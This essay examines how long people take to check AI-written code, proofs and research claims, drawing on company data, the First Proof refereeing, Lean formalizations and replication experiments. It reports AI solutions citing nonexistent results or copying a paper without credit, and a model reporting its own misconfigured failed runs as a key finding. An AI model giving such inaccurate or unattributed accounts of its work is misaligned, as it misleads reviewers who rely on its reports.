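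The renaming is quick to check only because a script made it. If the agent had edited the 210 files one at a time, it could have made a different mistake in any of them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the same distinction in Meta's rules for bulk edits. If a program fully specifies the transformation, Meta can vet the program once and then accept its changes without examining each one. Edits generated by a language model can vary from file to file, so each change goes through its own automated risk scoring and review.

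This makes it harder to interpret the figures on how much code reviewers now face. Adams and colleagues report that over a year at Meta, significant lines per human-merged change rose by 105.9% and changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases would give each developer about three times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. But the time needed to check code has grown much less than threefold if many of the added lines resemble the renaming, and it could have grown more than threefold if many resemble the payment change.

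### What company records show

The broadest evidence comes from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used its records to compare companies before and after they adopted AI coding tools. Companies adopted the tools at different times, so those that had not yet adopted them served as a comparison group. The comparison is reliable only if early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in similar ways.

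The August version of Chen and Stratton's paper covered 718 firms. After adopting AI agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more proposed changes, but the number of completed work items did not rise significantly. They attribute the gap to code review, because reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms and extends the data to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the November version's main estimates for AI agents.

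| Outcome | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Proposed changes | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| "Active review" | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Completed work items | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

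The figure for active review probably doesn't directly measure how much longer a check takes. The data consist of events such as comments, approvals and calendar entries, which don't show when someone was reading. If active review runs from a reviewer's first response to the approval, it includes the hours or days an author takes to make fixes.

The labour estimate suggests a much smaller increase. If review labour rose by 43.4% while the number of changes rose by 35.7%, then labour per change rose by only about 6%. This calculation is rough because the estimates may not cover the same firms or count changes in the same way. Total time to approval also rose by less than either the wait or the active review, which could not happen if all three were simple averages over the same reviews. Still, the result is consistent with reviewers working more mainly because they receive more changes, and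 with each change taking much longer because of queues and repeated rounds. Woodruff interprets the typical firm's response to AI as "reading harder", but the labour figures support this only weakly.

Some of the delay may come from a shortage of people who can check a given piece of code quickly. According to Woodruff, reviewers already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews, compared with 17.2% if reviewers had been chosen at random. A firm can generate more code for a payment system in an afternoon, but it takes longer to find or train another engineer who knows that system. In Chen and Stratton's model, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its present pace and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does.

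Tran and colleagues followed 3.52 million changes between April 2025 and April 2026, but their findings on review cover only C++. AI-generated changes had 1.92 times as many blocking threads, which are comments the author must resolve before merging. They had 1.39 times as many comments overall and took 1.19 times as long to merge. LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026), an article in a publication for engineering managers, took the comment counts to mean that reviewers had to work harder. The researchers also describe the counts as a sign of greater human effort.

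That may be true, but nobody measured the time reviewers spent, and the ratios aren't adjusted for the size of the changes. The median AI-generated change was 2.7 times as long as the median human-written one, so reviewers probably left fewer comments per line. Some of the comments may also have taken very little work. Two categories accounted for most of the extra automated warnings in AI-generated code, and one of them consisted almost entirely of warnings about header files, which contain definitions that C++ files share. A reviewer can point out a missing header in a few seconds. The paper doesn't connect the warnings to the comments, so it is unclear how many blocking threads were about headers.

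Other data also show that reviewers' attention grows more slowly than the size of a change. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. The study found that on teams with heavy AI use, review time was 91% higher and the average change was 154% larger, so review time per line was about a quarter lower. *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), by Reviewsaur, which sells a review tool, found that changes of over 1,000 lines got a quarter of the attention per line that mid-sized ones did. Averages per line can't show whether reviewers are skimming code that needs careful reading or correctly passing over lines like those in the renaming.

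*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in the repositories it examined, changes written by AI agents merged several times faster than human-written ones, and 50.2% of them received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-written changes. Some of these changes were presumably easy to check, but others may have had no real check at all. *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026) reports that the average engineer at the company Imprint merges four times as many changes as two years earlier, while incidents fell by 42% from one half-year to the next. Reviewing that many changes would have taken four times the hours unless each check took less time or standards dropped, and the fall in incidents gives no sign that standards dropped. But these are one company's own figures, and they don't include review hours.

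### Why AI-written code might be hard to review

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that reviewing an AI's change takes a better understanding of the system than making the change by hand. A programmer who tries to change code she doesn't understand usually can't get the change to work, so she discovers that she doesn't understand the code. A reviewer gets no such warning when an AI-written change already passes its tests. She has to judge her own understanding, and people are poor at that. Spinellis cites the illusion of explanatory depth and the Dunning–Kruger effect (the tendency of people with little skill to overrate their ability), and concludes that junior programmers are most at risk.

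Spinellis adds that human programmers make many kinds of mistakes, which a colleague who thinks differently may notice, while a language model's code is written to look plausible even when it is wrong. People also tend to check less when an automated system has made a recommendation, which is called automation bias.

If this account is right, we would expect reviewers to let more serious faults through in AI-written code, but the records don't show that. In Tran and colleagues' data, developers reverted AI-generated changes slightly less often than human-written ones (a ratio of about 0.9), and Chen and Stratton's November estimates show no significant change in bug reports. Neither measure is conclusive, because people revert or report only the faults they notice, and the worst may take longest to find.

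Spinellis's argument is stronger for faults that don't break anything. By early 2026, computing use had grown about 5% more, and memory use about 8% more, in functions written mostly by AI than in those written mostly by people. This wasteful code had passed review. Tran and colleagues also found no clear correlation between longer or more repeated reviews and whether inefficient code survived. Spending longer on the usual kind of check may not help if reviewers aren't looking for waste, or can't see it in code that reads well and gives the right answer.

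Developers' reports fit part of the account. In *Level Up!*, 40% said they encountered subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted authoring, while 26% said less often. Similarly, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. However, if plausible code made reviewers think they understood it, reviewing should feel easier, yet 56% said it left them more mentally drained than before. Perhaps each check feels easy and there are too many of them. To test the account properly, researchers would have to ask reviewers how well they understood a change and then quiz them on it.

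### Forecasts and timed reviews

No published study appears to have asked code reviewers to predict how long a check would take and then timed it. Chouchen, Olongo and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Code Review Completion Time in Modern Code Review*, noted that developers lacked tools for estimating a review before agreeing to do it. They built a model to predict when a review will be completed, but didn't compare its predictions with reviewers' own. It is therefore unknown how far off reviewers' estimates are for AI-written code. The closest evidence is the overruns in Yu and colleagues' chatbot tasks and METR's trial, but both involved people using AI to do a task.

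A few studies have timed code reviewers without asking them to predict how long they would take. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), some reviewers were given a ready-made review to save them time. With one type of ready-made review, they spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing review comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote their own. They had to read the supplied comments and decide whether to believe them. In the 2026 survey, however, 68% of developers thought AI had made their reviewing faster, and 11% thought it slower. AI tools have improved greatly since 2024, so the developers may be right. But nobody timed them, and METR's participants were wrong about a similar saving.

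The same survey offers weak evidence that reviewers also overestimate the effort. About 21% of respondents said that at least half the time, a change they had wanted to review turned out not to need it when they looked. Some had probably looked after a colleague had already dealt with the change, but others may have set aside time for a check that took only a glance.

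## What checking AI-written proofs takes

A reviewer can run code to see what it does, but she can only read a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. To check it, she has to confirm that the theorem is the one somebody wanted proved, follow the argument, check that the results it cites exist and cover the case at hand, and judge whether any of it is new. One of these tasks may take days while the other three may be quick, and she can't tell which one from the page count.

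Some AI-written proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies each step. Formalization, as mathematicians call translating a proof into such a language, removes only some of the reviewer's work.

| Task | Proof in prose | Complete Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the statement | Read the theorem and its definitions | Still the reviewer's job, and the definitions are now in code |
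| Follow the argument | Read every step | The computer does this |
| Check cited results | Look up each source | The computer does this, except for results the code assumes |
| Judge novelty | Search the literature or ask a specialist | Still the reviewer's job |

Some Lean proofs assume a great deal. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) describes a project at Imperial College London to formalize the theorem's proof while assuming what mathematicians knew by the 1980s. The finished Lean proof would show that a list of older results implies Fermat's Last Theorem, and a reviewer would still have to decide whether to trust those results.

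### Refereeing 39 solutions

In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems research problems that they have solved but not published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on ten problems. They received 39 solutions rather than 40 because a technical fault left one system without an answer to one problem. Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to referee the solutions. Grading ended on 8 June, and the organisers published everything two days later.

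Every solution went to two or three referees, so there were between 78 and 117 reports. If all 30 referees worked two full days and did no work afterwards, each report took half to three-quarters of a day on average. This is a rough estimate of the time they spent, since the organisers published no hours. The time needed could be longer, because a referee with four solutions to check in a two-day meeting has a reason to stop after half a day on each.

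The organisers asked the problem setters to estimate in advance how hard each problem was to solve, but their published method includes no forecast of refereeing time. The closest thing to a forecast is the number of referees, two or three, which the editors chose according to how intricate a solution seemed, relying partly on quick opinions from the problem's author. Without reading times, nobody can tell how well this worked. At least one solution had three referees but needed fewer. It relied on a "quoted theorem" that was essentially the statement it was supposed to prove, and credited the theorem to an earlier paper that contains no such result. All three referees noticed this, but anyone who looked up the citation could have rejected the solution without reading the rest.

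The grading rules required another kind of forecast from referees who found a gap and couldn't decide between minor and major revisions. They had to judge whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the gap without anyone reviewing the fix. By choosing "minor", they predicted that the next check would take no time.

The editors judged five solutions essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three. They rejected the other 19.

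### Why length misleads

The referees often remarked that the AI systems explained routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes writing only that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". A specialist may therefore be able to skim most of the pages, while the step the proof depends on may take up only one sentence.

Suppose a ten-page solution has nine pages of routine algebra, which a specialist reads at ten minutes a page, and a tenth page with an unsupported claim that takes her six hours to settle. A forecast of ten minutes a page gives 100 minutes, but she needs seven and a half hours, 4.5 times the forecast. If she can see at once that the claim is false, she can reject the solution in a few minutes, far less time than forecast.

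Both kinds of case turned up in the second batch. One solution to a problem about matroids, which are structures that generalise independence in algebra, depended on a "fact" that Abouzaid and colleagues say is not in the literature. Of the two citations for it, one covered a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, spent a lot of time working out how one might prove it, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. One solution to a probability problem used a lemma so strong that a slightly weaker version would settle a form of an open conjecture, so a reviewer who tried to confirm the lemma instead of asking where it came from might never finish.

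Other solutions probably took little time to reject. One had two false inequalities on its first page. A referee showed they were false by rescaling the shapes involved and seeing that the two sides grew at different rates. Several others were explicitly only partial solutions.

Referees could not tell from good writing how much checking a solution needed. Another matroid solution was generally lucid, but its most crucial step was missing. Bad writing also made correct solutions slower to check. The referees found one proof complete and correct, but one of them called it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated. Another solution was so pedantic in places that referees had trouble following it.

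Referees flagged missing or faulty references in more than half of the solutions. Some of these faults take expert knowledge to find. One rejected solution, about random processes, needed a result to hold everywhere but cited a theorem that held only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating that error.

The time needed to judge novelty depended even more on the reader. Three solutions to a problem about Möbius bands closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, and two of them didn't cite it. One of those two borrowed some passages line by line, including the labels. A comment in the reports shows that Schwartz was one of the referees, so he would almost certainly have recognized the borrowing. Another specialist might have had to search for the paper, or might have thought the ideas were new.

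First Proof's first batch, in February 2026, had no refereeing of this kind. The organisers made ten problems public, let anyone work on them for a week and did not grade the results, so people judged the solutions by informal consensus on a discussion site. The second batch suggests that early confidence in a solution deserves little weight until a specialist has read the proof, since the rejected solution with the "almost everywhere" error was presented as complete and unconditional. Buzzard reports that by April people had used AI to formalize solutions to three of the first-batch problems, which is a stricter check than informal consensus. A group in Beijing did two of the three in March, starting from AI-written answers, which took four days, 12,000 lines of Lean and about $2,000.

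### What Lean leaves to people

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. More papers could be faulty, since these three are only the ones people had found by mid-November.

Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains how far readers can trust such code. They must first check whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem.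 But a reviewer who saw that a paper came with Lean code, and so allowed no time for reading the statement, would have been wrong about what the computer had checked roughly one time in eight.

An expert can usually check quickly whether a Lean statement matches the theorem it is meant to express. For example, Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone competent in both Lean and mathematics would notice the error.

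The comparison takes much longer when the theorem uses concepts that Lean's main library, Mathlib, doesn't yet define. Human experts check Mathlib carefully, so a reviewer can rely on its definitions, but someone has to read any new ones. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. At the code-inspection rate of 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 28 hours to read the definitions and more than 1,250 to read everything. She could badly misjudge the job by counting all the imported code or by assuming that a proof accepted by Lean needs no further checking.

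Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. His reasoning is presumably that a mistake in the list of groups would probably make the statement false, and Lean would then reject any proof of it.

The code also has to compile, meaning the computer has to work through it without finding an error. This takes the reviewer's attention only at the start and the end, but it can delay her. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard describes checking it in another post on the Xena blog, *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it* (2026). His own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. The code compiled successfully on that machine, but it took nearly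 20 times as long as Mathlib does.

That proof is over 13.4 million lines long. Reading it at 200 lines an hour would take 67,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. A forecast based on its length would be far too high, because the reviewer needs to read only the statement, which is a couple of lines, and any definitions it uses.

Formal proofs of the same theorem can differ enormously in length. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

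### Forecasts of formalization time

If a reviewer won't accept a proof until someone has formalized it, the time to check it includes the time to formalize it. We can compare forecast and outcome for two large projects.

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a pyramid of cannonballs. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied partly on computer calculations. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls hoping for swift publication. Instead, twelve referees worked on the proof for years until they gave up, exhausted. Full publication came nearly eight years after submission. The delay prompted Hales to start Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof.

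The University of Pittsburgh's *The Changing Nature of Proof* reported Hales's forecast that the project would take about 20 work-years, or ten people working for two years. Hales later estimated that it had taken 20 work-years. That gives an overrun ratio of 1, which would be a remarkable success for a project of that size, but both figures are his own round estimates, and the first may have influenced the second.

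As Hales expanded the text to prepare it for formalization, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 another mathematician, Christian Marchal, introduced a better way of dividing up space, which made the final text much shorter. The forecast may have turned out right because this unexpected shortcut offset the unexpected extra work.

Flyspeck took more than 11 calendar years. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, the project's official account, dates its announcement to January 2003 and its completion to 10 August 2014. The article *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*, on the site experimentalmath.info, says that Hales expected the project to take 20 years, which would mean it finished more than eight years early. But the article seems to confuse work-years with calendar years. If the plan had been for ten people to do the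 20 work-years in two calendar years, the project would have finished more than nine years late.

Forecasts of how long it would take to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem were far too long. In *Formalising Fermat*, Buzzard (2022) thought people could probably reduce the proof to several very hard statements within five years, but said that a full formalization was a long way off. He then won a five-year, £1 million grant to reduce it to results from the 1980s. On 8 April 2026, he was still confident of doing that by 2029, but couldn't see a path to formalizing the whole proof by then. On 4 September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the complete proof, which Claude had written in 11 days, working largely on its own.

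Buzzard gave no date for the whole proof, so we can't calculate an exact ratio of actual to predicted time. But his April talk was 999 days before the start of 2029, and the announcement came 149 days after the talk, so the ratio is at most about 0.15.

In that talk Buzzard considered a much shorter forecast but rejected it. A team at Meta had just used AI to formalize a 700-page textbook in a week. At that pace, the full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 2,000 or 3,000 pages, would have taken three or four weeks. He rejected the comparison because the textbook, like AI's other successes up to then, needed only definitions that were simple or already in Mathlib, while Fermat's Last Theorem needs many difficult ones. When he asked an AI for one such definition, its first two attempts were wrong and the third was nearly right.

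These were good reasons for an expert to treat the case as special, but they made the forecast worse. Kahneman and Tversky warned that detailed knowledge can have this effect, though their main concern was forecasts that are too short. The result doesn't establish that simple scaling works, because AI tools improved between April and September and, as Buzzard pointed out, companies had been choosing their targets carefully.

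The 11 days also cover less work than the five-year grant. Claude followed an account of the original proof from 1995, while Buzzard is formalizing a modern one. He has also promised to add basic number theory definitions to Mathlib and to produce a document that helps people explore the argument. The 11 days are how long the formalization ran, not how many hours people spent on it, and Buzzard did not know what it had cost.

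### Estimating from the size of the statement

Hales and Buzzard relied on judgement. In software verification, where people prove that a program does what its specification says, researchers have looked for something they can measure before the proof exists. Matichuk and colleagues (2015) studied seL4, an operating system core whose developers proved its code correct with the proof assistant Isabelle. *QED at Large* (2020) reports that they found a quadratic relation between the size of a formal statement and the size of its proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the same pattern in seL4 and in the largest software proofs in a public archive.

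In a quadratic relation, a statement three times as large needs a proof about nine times as long. *QED at Large* describes another study of seL4, which found that effort rises in proportion to proof size, so effort should also grow with the square of statement size. Suppose a team took two weeks to prove one property and must now prove another whose statement is three times as large. A planner who simply triples the time will forecast six weeks, but the quadratic relation predicts 18. Her overrun ratio would be 3, the same factor by which the statement grew.

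The relation comes from proofs that people wrote about software, and it doesn't carry over to mathematics in general. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but its proof fills thousands of pages. In software, the statement has to describe what the program does, so it tends to grow with the amount there is to prove. The relation is also about writing proofs rather than reviewing them. A reviewer with a finished Lean or Isabelle proof can skip most of it, but she has to read the statement to know what the computer has checked, so a larger statement means more reading.

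A rule about typical sizes also predicts the worst cases poorly. *AutoSpec* (2026) analysed program proofs written by the AI model Claude Opus 5.5. In all but one category, the median theorem took eight to ten proof steps, but the largest tenth of theorems accounted for 48.5% of all steps. Most of the largest theorems concerned loops, recursion (procedures that call themselves) and conditions that must stay true while a program runs. Multiplying the number of theorems by the typical size would probably underestimate the work.

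The size of a code change is also a poor guide to the effort of verifying it. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a computer took 3.5 seconds to verify a one-line fix against a specification that described only the object being changed, and 19.9 seconds when the specification also covered more of the surrounding system. People can face the same problem on a much larger scale. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, updating the existing proofs took about a person-year.

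## What checking AI-written research claims takes

The proof checker Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from its premises, but no program can determine whether a claim about the world is true. That also depends on whether someone collected the data properly, analysed them sensibly and reported them accurately. A reviewer can check such a claim at several depths, and her time estimate depends largely on which depth she has in mind.

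Suppose the billing company asks an AI agent how to reduce late payments. The agent writes in a one-page memo that text-message reminders cut late payments by 18%, and cites a trial with 4,000 customers. An analyst could check that the cited paper exists, and then that its results match the memo. She could also rerun the analysis on the paper's published data, or try other reasonable choices in the analysis, such as counting a payment as late after seven days instead of one. Finally, she could repeat the trial with the company's own customers. The times in this table are invented.

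| Check | Time for this check | Running total | Overrun ratio for a 30-minute forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.07 |
| The source says what the memo claims | 25 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.9 |
| Rerun the analysis | 90 minutes | 2 hours | 3.9 |
| Test other analytic choices | 6 hours | 8 hours | 16 |
| Repeat the experiment | 60 hours over three months | 68 hours | 136 |

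A manager who asks the analyst to "check the memo" and allows half an hour probably means the first two checks. If the analyst thinks the manager also wants a rerun, her estimate will be four times as long as his, even if they agree on how long each step takes.

She can stop as soon as a check fails. If the paper turns out to be about emails, she can return the memo after 27 minutes. A source that doesn't exist may take longer to check than a real one, because she has to rule out a misspelt author or a changed title before concluding that the agent made it up.

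The same ambiguity affects general claims about how quickly research can be checked. *Replication Games*, a personal retrospective on events run by the Institute for Replication, says that people can replicate a prominent finding in a tiny fraction of the time the original paper took. That is plausible if replicating means rerunning the code of a paper that took two years to write, but much less plausible if it means repeating a three-month trial, which will take another three months.

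### Length and verification debt

The memo is a page long, but a full check would take 68 hours. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue in *Managing Verification Debt* that nobody can infer checking time from the length of an AI's output. A brief answer may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. They say the time depends on the novelty of the contribution, the available evidence, the reviewer's expertise and the consequences of relying on the output. They suggest that an expert may need minutes to assess a claim that would take a novice days.

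How confident the analyst needs to be depends on the consequences. If the company only wants to try reminders for a month, she can reasonably stop after reading the paper. If it plans to borrow money against the expected savings, she should probably check further.

Celik and Al-Hashimi's commentary offers a framework without timings or other measurements, and they describe its proposals as testable propositions. Its argument about length fits what First Proof's referees found with proofs, but the commentary doesn't show how often length misleads people or by how much.

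Their term *verification debt* means the checking still needed before anyone can rely on a claim. The debt begins when people use the claim without checking it. The memo creates no debt until the finance team writes the 18% into next year's budget, and the debt then grows as other plans come to depend on the budget. If the analyst later finds that the true figure is 6%, somebody has to revisit all of those plans, which her original estimate for checking the memo would not have included. Delay can also lengthen the check itself, because people forget where a claim came from and what assumptions it depends on.

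Celik and Al-Hashimi propose keeping a map that links each claim to its sources, assumptions and tests. At set points, which they call decision gates, a named person would have to complete the outstanding checks or explicitly accept the risk of going on without them. Updating the map also takes time, and they recommend that studies measure how much.

*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) uses "verification debt" more broadly, to mean the unresolved claims that pile up when a research community produces work faster than it can check it. A field can have a large debt in this sense even if nobody has relied on any of the claims yet. The paper also argues that polished figures and citations, like fluent prose, are becoming weaker signs of reliable work.

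### Reading a report

At least one forecast of reading time seems to have been about right. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight entries at a three-day research event on AI incidents. The organisers estimated that each report would take 20 to 30 minutes, including written feedback, or between two hours 40 minutes and four hours for all eight. Schipper read seven in one long evening and the last the next day, and thought the estimate was about right, but gives no measured total.

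The estimate of 20 to 30 minutes per report covered a single pass. Afterwards, Schipper ran a short script that compared the scores for the first four reports with those for the last four. The average presentation score had risen from 2.50 to 3.25 out of 5. The later reports might have been better written, so Schipper reopened the first four and decided two of the earlier judgements had been too harsh. Scoring every report by the same standard therefore took longer than estimated, though Schipper doesn't say how much longer.

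This check was also fairly shallow, because Schipper asked whether an outsider could verify each report's central claim, which is much quicker than verifying the claim. Nothing in the account indicates how much of the reports AI had written.

Chat records are another possible source of evidence about checking, but they don't show how long people spend reading. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages between 1,819 academic scientists and ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, such as by asking it to clarify, check or revise something. They did so more often when a request called for more scientific expertise. But the records leave out any checking done outside the chat, such as reading a cited paper, and the follow-ups include requests that aren't checks, such as asking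 for a shorter paragraph. All three researchers are employees or contractors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### Rerunning the analysis

The best data on how long checking takes come from reruns of published analyses. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, most with three members. Each team received a social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors and run up to two robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under a different analysis.

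Some teams worked without AI, others could use ChatGPT as they liked, and AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT without reading the paper, data or code themselves. The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the AI-led results are a poor guide to what current AI agents can do. The papers were also human-written, so the experiment measured how AI affects checking, not how hard AI-written research is to check.

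| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Average minutes to first major error | 111 | 130 | 153 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

The minutes are clock time from the start of the event, so they include reading the paper and dividing up the work. If everyone in a human-only team worked on the rerun throughout, 82 minutes amounts to nearly four hours of labour. A planner who allowed one reviewer 82 minutes could therefore be allowing far too little time.

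These cases were also favourable because the organisers had already reproduced the chosen results with only small adjustments, such as changing file paths. Code that nobody has run on a second computer could take much longer to rerun. But a rerun might be quicker than any of these if an AI agent supplies a script that rebuilds every result.

The averages for reproducing the results presumably include only teams that succeeded, which would leave out 22 of the 35 AI-led teams. If those 22 had all kept trying for the full seven hours, the average time for the AI-led teams would have been about five and a half hours instead of three.

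Times also varied more among the AI-assisted teams, with a standard deviation of 85 minutes, compared with 40 for human-only teams. (The paper labels these figures standard errors, but its percentages show that they are standard deviations.) Even a planner who knew the average time for each type of team would therefore have made larger errors when forecasting for a single AI-assisted team than for a human-only one.

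Brodeur and colleagues held focus groups with 25 participants. Those from AI-assisted teams said AI had sped up their work, but their teams had taken 11 minutes longer on average to reproduce the results, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some participants may have been thinking of other parts of the day, such as writing routine code. The developers in METR's 2025 trial similarly misjudged the time they had just spent.

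Finding errors took much longer than the times in the table suggest. Each study contained coding errors that the original researchers had made by accident and that the organisers already knew about. The average team missed 85% of them. The average time to the first major error also covers only teams that found one. The 35 AI-led teams found eight major errors between them, so at most eight teams can have contributed to their 153-minute average.

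Someone who plans a check around the time it takes to find one error will therefore miss most errors. The experiment doesn't show how long it would have taken to find them all, because teams had to stop after seven hours and could leave earlier.

There is no separate timing for testing other analytic choices, but seven hours is an upper limit for two checks. Members of 26 of the 33 human-only teams reported running two good robustness checks in that time, along with everything else. Teams only had to try two, but a typical analysis involves many choices, so a reviewer who wanted to know whether a result survived most of them would need longer.

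Cost estimates also suggest that checking a whole paper takes longer than checking a few results. Brodeur and colleagues cite one estimate that reproducing a study from one of ten leading economics journals costs about $365 on average, and another that the American Economic Association's data checks cost $750 per article. At an assumed $60 an hour, those amounts would pay for about 6 and 12.5 hours of work. Some of the money presumably goes to other things, so these are rough upper limits on the labour.

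### When a rerun succeeds but the claim is wrong

A rerun can succeed without supporting the claim, just as Lean can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes between the claim an author makes, the artefact a computer runs (such as a statistical script), and the resulting verdict (such as "p < 0.05"). A reliable tool ensures that the verdict follows from the artefact, but not that the artefact matches the claim. If the script used only customers who had agreed to receive texts, the analyst could reproduce the 18% exactly, and the memo would still be wrong about customers in general.

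*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a similar problem that arose when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave AI models tasks from its own work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do.

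A reviewer who reran the experiment with the same settings would probably have seen similar failures and accepted the finding. Opening a few of the failed runs would have been a quicker and better check, and might have revealed the problem in minutes, but she would have had to suspect the settings to think of it.

Epoch's staff graded the outputs by the standard they expect of employees. The two leading models in that October round, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues note that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs from a human, so someone still has to find and fix each mistake. But they had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Someone who still allows time to correct each chart is probably overestimating the work.

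*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, which tested six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. A manager who used the index to decide how much checking each model's work needed would have planned the same amount for both. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model how good its report is won't give a reliable estimate either.

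These scores can't be converted into checking time. A report that meets 65% of the requirements might have one serious flaw that takes a day to find, or a dozen obvious ones. Epoch AI's October summary doesn't include how long grading took. In Epoch's earlier trial, *How close is AI to taking my job*, each task took 30 to 60 minutes, but that included prompting the AI as well as analysing its output.

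### The backlog of untested ideas

If AI produces research claims faster than people can test them, untested claims will accumulate. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put into more research. They also reported substantial demand for ways to verify AI output.

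A backlog can grow even when everyone has judged the effort of checking correctly. Suppose a laboratory can test two hypotheses a month, and each test takes exactly as long as planned. If AI raises the number of new hypotheses from two a month to five, the backlog will grow by 36 a year, while the overrun ratio (actual time divided by planned time) stays at 1.

The survey's other findings favour this simpler explanation. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI has helped less in the laboratory than elsewhere. Codreanu similarly told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. Misjudgement could add to the backlog if scientists expected each test to be quick and so took on more hypotheses.

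## How a short time estimate leads to missed errors

An estimate that is too short leads to missed errors when it makes the reviewer stop before she has met her standard. She may set aside half an hour and run out of time. Or, if she expected any fault to turn up quickly, she may treat a short check that finds nothing as good evidence that the output is sound. The estimate does little harm if she keeps working until she has met her standard.

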